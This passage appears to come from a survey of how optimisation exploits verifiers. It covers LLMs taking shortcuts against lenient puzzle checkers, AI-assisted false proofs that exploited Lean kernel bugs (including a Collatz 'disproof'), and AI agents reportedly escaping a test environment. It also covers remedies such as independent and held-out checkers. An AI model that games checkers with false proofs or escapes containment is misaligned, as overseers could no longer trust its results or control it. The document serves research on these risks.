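A model can also exploit a checker that makes no mistakes, if the checker tests too little. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, using logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound, and the model must find a general rule that explains the labels.

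Suppose train 0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train 1 has a blue car and is westbound. A good answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The answer "train 0 is eastbound" also gives the right labels, so a checker that tests only the labels accepts it. To detect such shortcuts, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars but kept their colours and other features. The red-car rule still works after the renaming, but an answer that depends on the name "train 0" fails.

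They gave 1,000 puzzles to each of 16 model set-ups. Five of these produced shortcuts.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning effort | 32 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 4 |

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models whose training rewarded answers that passed an automatic checker. None of the eight models without such training used shortcuts, but neither did two OLMo 3 models with it, or GPT-5 mini at low reasoning effort. Helff and colleagues also had to presume how OpenAI's models were trained. OLMo 3.1, which did use shortcuts, had the same kind of training as the 32B version of OLMo 3, but for longer, which suggests that shortcuts can appear late in training.

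A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the lenient checker and the other with the strict checker, which renames the objects. For the first copy, the scores from both checkers rose together until about step 250. The lenient score then kept rising while the strict score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. For the copy trained against the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero.

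The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can find an unintended way to earn a reward and then favour it. It doesn't show a model exploiting an unsound checker, because the lenient checker is sound for the property it tests, and "train 0 is eastbound" does give the right labels. Reinforcement learning could also find and favour a false proof, but finding one is probably much harder, because a kernel bug is less obvious than listing names instead of finding a rule.

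### Comparator

In 2025 Rute asked for an official tool that compares a submitted proof with a trusted copy of the theorem. By January 2026 Lean had one, called comparator. Whoever wants a proof writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file. Comparator processes the untrusted proof in a restricted environment and exports the result as plain text. It then checks that the theorem is present, matches the trusted statement and uses only permitted axioms. It also runs the kernel on the exported proof. These checks would catch both DeepSeek's missing theorem and the redefined plus sign.

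That month, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) presented a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that showed the value of exporting to text. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. Hanson's proof took a few lines, while the real one is very long. A metaprogram created a malformed number in the computer's memory, and the kernel's fast arithmetic gave contradictory answers about its size.

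The proof passed lean4checker and SafeVerify, which load Lean's compiled files directly into memory. It failed in comparator because exporting the malformed number as text turned it into an ordinary number. GasStationManager fixed SafeVerify within six hours.

Henrik Böving, who works on comparator, explained that everyday Lean is designed for well-meaning users and takes shortcuts to run faster. Comparator instead treats submitted files as malicious. He described it as a judge that nobody can trick without finding a bug in the kernel.

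### Searching for proofs of False

In March 2026, Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to look for soundness bugs in proof checkers and reported seven proofs of False in Rocq. The search found none in Lean's official kernel and three in two other Lean checkers.

In July, Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's official kernel with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel could accept a definition containing a free variable, a placeholder separated from the context that gave it meaning. Version 4.32.1, released on 22 July, fixed the bug (Lean, 2026). Exploiting it required running a metaprogram in the same process as the kernel, and such a metaprogram could already make Lean accept a false proof in more direct ways. The bug did not affect Comparator.

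Both were directed searches, so they don't show how often a model trained to prove theorems would end up exploiting such a bug.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture has been open for nearly a century.

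On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of False and reported the bug.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained the failure in a postmortem that skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean lets users define types that have parameters and contain one another. To handle a type nested inside another, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If nothing in the original definition used a parameter, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked the expression in that position. An invalid expression there could lead to a proof of False.

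Nanoda did check that position, but an unrelated bug kept it from verifying one detail of a projection, an expression that picks out one part of a structured object. The "disproof" passed both checkers because the position that the official kernel ignored held an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted.

The developers fixed the official kernel within an hour of the report and released the fix as version 4.32.2 the same day (Lean, 2026). Comparator alone would not have stopped the proof, because the invalid expression was still present after the export and the official kernel accepted it. Nanoda's bug had been fixed a week before the report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

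Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, showed that the same fault allowed a proof of 0 = 1 even with the kernel's strictest settings. Lean listed no axioms for the proof, so a user checking for suspicious assumptions would have found none. Brossard advised organisations that rely on Lean for security to recheck their existing proofs with a corrected kernel.

Kumar was probably demonstrating a bug rather than trying to settle the conjecture. Lean's developers credit him with discovering the fault and say his proof demonstrated that one proof could exploit bugs in both checkers. A proof that exploits two unrelated faults is unlikely to arise by accident. In the post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), one of the two formal-methods specialists who wrote it says Kumar used the bug "cheekily" to launch his company. The company uses Candle, a formally verified proof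 checker that Kumar co-wrote, so he had a commercial reason to draw attention to Lean's bugs.

These accounts don't make clear what Kumar asked the AI to do. It may have been looking for a bug from the start, or it may have found one while working on the conjecture. Kumar believes it was a coincidence that the nanoda bug had been reported so recently, but he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested that both bugs were discovered at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had become available.

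### What de Moura and Paulson concluded

De Moura called the fault an error in the implementation, not in Lean's underlying logic. He concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the proof passed both programs only because each had a different bug, but that users must keep both up to date. Brossard quotes him as saying that "this is going to keep happening" because AI systems are very good at exploiting kernel bugs.

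In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, a co-creator of the proof assistant Isabelle, objected to how much systems such as Lean put into the kernel. He was careful not to gloat, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

In HOL Light, a proof assistant with a kernel of about 500 lines, code outside the kernel builds complicated types out of simpler ones. A mistake in that code can make a proof fail but cannot cause an invalid proof to be accepted. Lean's kernel handles these types itself, and the Collatz bug was in that part of the kernel. This design also lets Lean compute with recursive functions inside the kernel and keep complete proofs for other programs to check.

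Breitner has since developed lean-inductive-models, which translates these types into simpler forms that a smaller checker could validate. This would reduce Lean's dependence on the most complicated part of its kernel without replacing the kernel.

### More kernel bugs in August

The Collatz case led to a wider review of the kernel. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list five confirmed soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the one Kumar used (Lean, 2026). Two of the five affected people who relied on comparator without a second kernel.

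Lean (2026) fixed more faults on 21 August, in version 4.33.1. The table lists three of them alongside the Collatz bug and shows how nanoda handled false proofs based on each.

| Fault in the official kernel | Nanoda |
|---|---|
| It skipped an expression in a nested type (Collatz). | An old version accepted the proof because of a different bug. |
| Its answer on whether two expressions were equal depended on earlier questions. | Rejected the proofs. |
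| It skipped a safeguard when it could not tell whether a type was a proposition. | Accepted the proof. |
| A counter in memory could overflow and corrupt the kernel's data. | Not affected. |

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the equality fault after using the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent then wrote two different false proofs that exploited it. Selsam also submitted a model-written exploit for the proposition fault.

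The fault with equality arose because the kernel saved time by storing the results of successful equality tests and combining them. The test is incomplete, so it can confirm that A equals B and that B equals C but fail to confirm that A equals C. By combining the stored results, the kernel could later accept that A equals C. Each stored result was correct, but the same test could now give different results at different points in one definition. The false proofs used that inconsistency to derive False.

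The counter fault was a memory-management bug, not a logical error. The kernel keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object in memory. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a proof could overflow this count and make the kernel use memory it had already released. The August release also replaced an arithmetic library whose older versions could give wrong results in rare cases.

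### The Lean Kernel Arena

A presentation by Lean (2026) lists several independent kernels. Nanoda and nanobruijn are written in Rust, and lean4lean is written in Lean. Anyone can write another and submit it to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs all the kernels on the same tests. According to the presentation, disagreements between kernels reveal bugs that would otherwise stay hidden.

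Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* records how 18 checkers in the arena handled a false proof based on the equality fault. Twelve rejected it, including nanoda, lean4lean and the corrected official kernel, and two gave no verdict. The four that accepted it were an older official kernel, two independent checkers called rpylean and nyaya, and a program called parse-only. Rechecking the older kernel's result with rpylean would therefore have produced a second false acceptance.

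The older official kernel was version 4.28.0, so the fault had existed for at least five releases before the August fix. It was probably already there in March, when Stérin's search found no proof of False in the official kernel. A failed search by one model is weak evidence that a kernel is sound.

Separately written kernels can also share mistakes. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its code for these types was ported from the official code, much as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared faulty pooling code. Someone can also design a proof to exploit a different bug in each checker, as the Collatz case showed. Acceptance by two checkers is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the checkers failed independently.

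### Proofs that trust the compiler

A second kernel offers no protection against errors in a calculation that it accepts without checking. Lean's tactic "native_decide" compiles a calculation into an ordinary program, runs it and accepts the result without a step-by-step derivation. This is much faster, but the proof is only sound if Lean's compiler and the compiled versions of library functions are correct. If one of those versions differs from its mathematical definition, a proof can use both to derive a contradiction.

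GasStationManager found the tactic in 11 of the miniF2F solutions by Kimina-Prover, another model trained by reinforcement learning. All of Kimina-Prover's other solutions passed SafeVerify. In the one example that GasStationManager describes in detail, the tactic only counted the members of a small set, so using it doesn't mean the model was exploiting a bug.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, presented another false proof of the theorem. The proof relied on trust in the compiler and on a bug in a function that extracts part of a string. The company's researchers had found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The kernel was not at fault. Lean lists trust in the compiler among the axioms of a proof that uses "native_decide", so a checker that permits only the standard axioms will reject such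 a proof.

### Whether a false proof could survive inspection

Max and Thomas, the two specialists who wrote about Kumar's company, have bet $256 on whether a more convincing false proof will appear within a year. Max wins if an AI-written false proof of a significant result passes comparator and holds up for at least 48 hours while experienced Lean users examine it.

Max expects this to happen because reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and the models are becoming more capable. Thomas expects Lean users to find the flaw sooner. Lean's front end rejects the invalid definition from the Collatz proof when someone writes it as ordinary source code, and users could run this test automatically on every definition in a suspicious proof. He worries more about a small exploit in a very large proof, which people would struggle to read.

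The bet covers only proofs that attract attention. Gopinathan found the Collatz bug three days after publication, but people tend to scrutinize a claim to have settled a famous conjecture. They might never check a false lemma in a long proof about software, and in a training run nobody reads most of the proofs that earn a reward.

Max also points out that it is unclear how OpenAI's models found the bugs the company reported. If OpenAI asked them to search for bugs, the reports are further evidence that models can find them on request. If a model found one while being rewarded for proving theorems, ordinary training would have led it to a flaw in the kernel itself, something DeepSeek's model never found.

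## What acceptance is worth after optimisation, and the proposed remedies

How far to trust an accepted network or proof depends on how often the verifier accepts bad candidates and how rare good candidates are.

Suppose a share p of the candidates is good, meaning that the property holds, and the verifier accepts all of these. It also accepts a share f of the bad ones. The share of bad candidates among those it accepts is then

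f(1 − p) / [p + f(1 − p)].

Let f be 10⁻⁴, so that the verifier accepts one in 10,000 bad candidates. If one candidate in a hundred is good, about 1% of the accepted candidates are bad. If only one in a million is good, the verifier accepts about 100 bad candidates for each good one, so about 99% of the accepted candidates are bad. The verifier is equally reliable in both cases, but the second task is harder. This matters for strong models because people will ask them for proofs and designs that are very hard to find, and because these models can produce millions of candidates.

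Rejecting good candidates makes the problem worse. If the verifier accepts only 1% of the good candidates when p is 0.01, about half of the candidates it accepts are bad. An incomplete verifier is harmless only if f is exactly zero.

A second checker helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. If it has the same error rate, the two together accept one in 100 million bad candidates. Even when p is 10⁻⁶, only about 1% of the candidates that pass both are bad. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) multiplies failure rates in this way for redundant parts of a system, provided the failures are independent.

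### Resampling against imperfect tests

The simplest way to optimise against a verifier is resampling, generating new answers until one passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of programming problems with a few tests per problem. Those tests served as the verifier. It used larger sets of tests, which played no part in the selection, to check whether accepted programs were correct.

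Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. For several weak models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so these models could not match GPT-4o by resampling, even with unlimited computing power.

A formula in Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows why. If the verifier accepts every good answer, the chance of ending up with a correct answer after N attempts at one task is

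(p/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ], where s = p + f(1 − p).

The first factor, the share of accepted answers that are correct, does not depend on N. The second, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt, rises toward 1 as N grows. With p = 10⁻⁶ and f = 10⁻⁴, 10,000 attempts give a 64% chance of an accepted answer but only a 0.6% chance of a correct one.

Across a set of tasks, answers accepted late are more likely to be wrong than those accepted early. Stroebl and colleagues found that most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model. The model solves the easy ones within a few attempts, so later attempts go to tasks with a low p, where an accepted answer is less reliable. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts.

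Stroebl and colleagues exempt proof checkers from this limit, calling them "oracle" verifiers because an accepted proof is guaranteed to be correct. That guarantee assumes that the particular checker is sound, and the kernel bugs of 2026 show that this assumption can fail. Blind resampling would still probably almost never hit a bug like the one in the Collatz "disproof", but training is more worrying because it can change f.

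### Why f does not stay fixed

Iyengar measured f, the share of wrong programs that pass, on the original HumanEval tests. Across 17 models, f rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues in effect measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which also depends on p, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. For illustration, suppose the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%. With these values of f, about 3% of the strong model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's.

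A strong model's wrong programs are probably closer to correct ones, and fail only in unusual cases that a short list of tests misses. A value of f measured on one model's output is therefore a poor guide to its value for another model, or for the same model after more training. Iyengar found a partial remedy for verifiers that give a score. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models let through more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. After he reset the threshold for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine of the 19 did. This remedy doesn't work for a checker that answers only "pass" or "fail", because it has no threshold to reset.

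Reinforcement learning can raise f much further, because it makes accepted candidates more common. In a rough model, p starts at 10⁻⁶ and f at 10⁻⁴, and training makes every kind of accepted candidate a thousand times more common relative to the rejected ones. The network then produces one good candidate and 100 false acceptances for every thousand rejected candidates. The unchanged verifier now accepts about 9% of bad candidates instead of 0.01%.

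In this model, 99% of the accepted candidates are bad both before and after training, because training increased good and bad ones by the same factor. Real training could raise or lower that share. A trick that works on every problem is probably easier to learn than a separate valid proof for each one, but training also makes a model better at finding valid proofs.

### When a second checker helps less

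Multiplying two checkers' false-acceptance rates assumes that their errors are independent. Suppose instead that the second checker accepts a tenth of the bad candidates that the first accepts. If each checker accepts a fraction f = 10⁻⁴ of bad candidates, and a fraction p = 10⁻⁶ of all candidates are good, then 91% of the candidates that pass both checkers are bad, compared with 1% if the errors were independent.

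Iyengar's data on language models that judge mathematics answers show that real checkers can be far from independent. On average, a judge accepted 50.7% of the wrong answers. A third of the wrong answers convinced at least six of eight judges, compared with the 15% or so expected if the judges had made independent mistakes.

Adding judges can even make the results worse if the majority decides. On these problems, a majority of nine calls accepted 5.2% more wrong answers than a single call did, but only 2.6% more correct ones, so a slightly larger share of the accepted answers was wrong. But on a set of difficult science questions, a majority of nine accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones. Requiring every judge to agree could never increase the number of wrong answers accepted, but it would reject more correct ones.

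Formal checkers can share errors because they share code, as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did. Even if their bugs are unrelated, a deliberate search can fool two checkers at once. Suppose a proof can contain a separate trick for each checker, the tricks don't interfere with each other, and each works once in 10,000 tries. Perfecting one trick and then the other takes about 20,000 tries, while waiting for a random candidate that fools both checkers takes about 100 million. The Collatz "disproof" combined two unrelated faults in this way.

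### The case for a sound checker

If f is zero, every accepted candidate is good, no matter how rare good candidates are or how hard anyone searches. This is why some researchers would put most of the effort into the checker. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that people need to understand only the specification and a proof checker, which can be as short as a few hundred lines. They need not understand the powerful AI system itself, or even the proof that it is safe. Because checking a proof is easier than finding one, people can leave the finding to a system they don't trust.

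Kang and Kim (2026) prove in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that if a checker decides each candidate correctly, its acceptances are right whatever program proposes the candidates. A better proposer changes only the order in which candidates arrive. Work on a sound checker therefore stays useful as models improve, but a checker that is only hard to fool must be retested with each new model.

It is hard to know that f is zero. The claim that a checker accepts only valid proofs covers every possible input, so no number of passed tests can establish it. Kang and Kim list three responses: recheck each proof with an independent program, prove the checker correct, or keep it small enough for people to inspect. Proving it correct requires another checker and a set of axioms, which could in principle be inconsistent. Kang and Kim still consider this a good trade, because every proof relies on the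 same axioms and logicians have studied them for a century.

A sound checker will also reject some true claims. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no fixed formal system can certify every safe behaviour once behaviours become complex enough. Such incompleteness limits what people can prove, but it does not produce false certificates.

### Network verifiers that write out their proofs

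Modern network verifiers are far longer than a few hundred lines of code and often call a commercial solver. Isac, Barrett and colleagues addressed this in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) by making Marabou write a proof that a smaller program can check.

A tiny network is enough to show how this works. Let x range over [−1, 1], let h = relu(x), and let the output be h − x + 0.1. The property is that the output stays positive, so a violation would need h − x ≤ −0.1. The proof splits this into two cases:

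- If the unit is on, then h = x, and the violation becomes 0 ≤ −0.1.
- If the unit is off, then h = 0 and x ≤ 0. Adding −x ≤ −0.1 and x ≤ 0 gives 0 ≤ −0.1 again.

For each case, the verifier records the multipliers for the inequalities, as an exact solver does when it writes out its proof. The checker confirms that the sums are correct and that the cases cover every possibility.

Proof production succeeded in almost all cases on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks and added little to the running time. The first checker was an ordinary C++ program, so users had to trust its code and rounding. Desmartin and colleagues later rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved the mathematical results behind the algorithm.

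A checker of this kind that works in exact arithmetic removes the need to trust the solver's rounding, tolerances or search code. Harder problems take more computation because the proof needs an entry for every case, and a hard query can have a very large number of cases. The 2022 method also depends on piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU, so it doesn't cover the vision transformers on which Marabou produced its false proofs.

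The checker also has to translate the network file into inequalities itself, using verified code. If it takes the inequalities from the verifier, it will accept a correct proof about a mistranslated network, such as one whose average pooling layer has the wrong window spacing. Even with a correct translation, the proof is about the idealised network, so it needs an allowance like Murray's for rounding in the deployed one.

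The fastest competition tools could support something similar. Each of their bounds depends on a set of straight lines, and a checker could confirm that the lines lie on the correct side of each activation function, then recompute the bound with outward rounding. The competition gives developers little reason to build this, because Ladner and colleagues don't require evidence for a claimed proof. Awarding points only for proofs that pass a checker would remove most of the guesswork about false proofs, but it would probably exclude many tools at first.

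### Checks that training never saw

Checking an exact proof at every training step would take too long, but the proof is needed only at the end. An engineer can train against a fast, unreliable bound and then use a different verifier for the final decision. This approach doesn't require a perfect verifier, because training can fit a network to a verifier's mistakes only if those mistakes affect the training signal.

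In the rough model above, reinforcement learning raised f for the training verifier to 9%. Suppose a second verifier, not used in training, wrongly accepts one in 10,000 of the candidates that fooled the first. Then only 1% of the candidates that pass both are bad. Training has not weakened the second verifier, provided that its errors are still independent.

Stroebl and colleagues found false acceptances only because they judged programs with different tests from the ones they used to select them. For neural networks, Tobler and colleagues' sound certifier provided this separate check. It confirmed nearly all the certificates but needed up to 19 hours of computation per network.

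Repeated use weakens the protection a held-out verifier gives. Suppose engineers train 100 bad networks independently and release any that passes a held-out verifier with a false-acceptance rate of f = 10⁻⁴. The chance of accepting at least one is about 1%, compared with 0.01% for a single network. If the engineers also adjust the training after each rejection, the verifier becomes part of the training loop, and its error rate on the next network is unknown.

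Even keeping a checker out of a language model's training is hard. Lean's kernels and their bug reports are public, so a model may have read about a checker without receiving rewards from it. This may have happened in the Collatz case.

This remedy closes gaps found only in the training verifier, but leaves errors that both verifiers share. For example, if both verifiers analyse the idealised network, neither accounts for rounding in the deployed one. The final verifier doesn't need to be held out of training if it is known to be sound, but holding it out matters more as doubt about its soundness grows, so the two proposals conflict less than they seem to.

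### Attacks on accepted networks

Attacking a network after the verifier has accepted it takes little compute, and a successful attack is conclusive because anyone can rerun the network on the input it found. Murray rechecked each of his counterexamples in exact arithmetic, so their validity doesn't depend on the program that found them. Attacks on the running network can also reveal errors that no analysis of the idealised network would show.

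A failed attack gives much less assurance. If attacks expose nine out of ten false acceptances, f falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵. This helps when p is 0.01, but when p is 10⁻⁶, 91% of the surviving candidates are still bad. The detection rate also depends on the kind of violation. Attacks often found Zombori and colleagues' single-pixel backdoor but hardly ever the nine-pixel version. Retraining on everything an attack finds may produce networks like those in *SoundnessBench*, whose violations attacks cannot find, so engineers should reserve some attacks for the final test.

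Kang and Kim prove that when a search for violations must handle programs of any kind and stops after a set number of attempts, it will miss violations in infinitely many unsafe programs. This limit doesn't apply to the idealised ReLU networks in most of this literature, because a complete verifier can in principle decide whether they contain violations, although the time this takes is an obstacle.

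### Limiting what the verifier returns

The verifier affects training only through the feedback it returns, and a gradient carries far more information about the verifier's errors than a counterexample or a pass-or-fail answer does. An engineer worried about soundness can therefore withhold the numerical bound and return only counterexamples. This rules out certified training against that verifier, so the engineer needs another source of gradients, such as a second bound used for training but not as proof.

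Even if the verifier returns only pass or fail, the risk of a false acceptance grows with the number of queries. If the verifier accepts a bad candidate with probability f, the chance of at least one false acceptance among Q bad candidates is at most Q × f. With f = 10⁻⁴, a limit of 100 queries keeps this chance to at most 1%. But if each candidate is good with probability p, finding a good one takes about 1/p queries. If p is 0.01, 100 queries will probably be enough. If p is 10⁻⁶, the search takes about a million queries and produces about 100 false acceptances. A query limit therefore protects easy tasks, where false acceptances are less of a problem to begin with.

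Hiding which checker rejected a candidate is more promising. If the search gets only whether both checkers accepted, it can't finish an exploit for one checker before starting on the other, so it again needs about 100 million tries instead of 20,000. However, legitimate training also gets less guidance. Hiding this information also fails against anyone who can run copies of the checkers privately, which is easy when they are open source.

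### Specifications and models of the world

The discussion so far covers only candidates that violate the stated property. A candidate can also satisfy the property and still be bad, because the property doesn't capture what people wanted. A second verifier wouldn't catch this, because it checks the same property. If the specification lets through one bad candidate in 1,000 and verifier errors let through one in 10,000, a perfect verifier would remove only about a tenth of the false acceptances.

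The specification for robustness to small changes in an image is a short inequality, but the specification for an AI system that acts in the world may have to describe harm to people. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore define guaranteed safe AI in terms of three parts: a verifier, a safety specification, and a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. They grade each part by how much safety it would give. The scale for world models starts with no model at all, and a model verified against the laws of physics is near the top.

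The guarantee depends heavily on the world model. They calculate that if the model has a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps guarantees safety in the real world only with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million and n at a million, that is 37%. By comparison, a verifier that wrongly accepts one candidate in 10,000 would hardly matter.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that anyone can model the physical world well enough to derive strong guarantees. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, raises the same objection to proposals that would require a model of human biology, which he considers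 far beyond the state of the art. He supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

Omohundro answered in the comments on Dickson's post that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, that each branch of engineering has its own formal models, and that engineers can design systems to make proofs about them feasible. Other commenters replied that no one can derive how water freezes under pressure from the basic laws without looking at experiments. One asked how to specify that a series of innocent requests from a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. Proving that the program itself resists attack is much easier, because it doesn't require describing everything the program might affect.

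Omohundro then described a narrower aim, which is to prove that software has no security holes and that hardware does not leak cryptographic keys, so that infrastructure can withstand attacks by AI systems. A commenter pointed out that a hostile AI could act outside that infrastructure, and Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem. The narrower aim is far more plausible than proving that an AI system will never cause harm, but achieving it would guarantee much less.

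In reply to the general objection, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that world models can include their own uncertainty, and that every other approach to safety also relies on assumptions about the world, usually without stating them. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This last argument is weaker, because a planner only needs a model that is accurate along its planned path, and can correct its course on the way, while a safety proof has to cover everything that could happen.

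Optimisation can exploit a specification just as it exploits a verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure of harm that works in normal situations may fail once a system optimises for it. As a partial safeguard, they require specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that further optimisation gains nothing.

In their plan for training automated provers, one model translates informal mathematics into formal statements and another tries to prove them. Statements that turn out to be both provable and useful for other proofs become training examples of correct translation. A mistranslation that makes a theorem easier to prove is more likely to pass the provability test, even if the proof checker is perfect. Requiring the statement to be useful in other proofs should catch some of these errors, but not all.

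Kang and Kim apply a similar analysis to the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. The environment's designers had treated its package registry as a channel for downloading software, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. No one had proved the environment safe, but according to Kang and Kim, a proof based on the designers' model of the environment would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped.

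A boundary of this kind is easier to model than the whole world, and *Containment Verification* (2026) attempts a proof about one. The proof covers the program that passes an AI system's actions to the outside, and it holds for any action the AI might choose, so users don't need to trust the AI or its training. They must still trust the policy that defines which actions are allowed, the match between the formal model and the real program, and the assumption that every external effect passes through the boundary. They must also trust the Dafny verifier and compiler, so a soundness bug in Dafny could invalidate the result even if the boundary is described perfectly.
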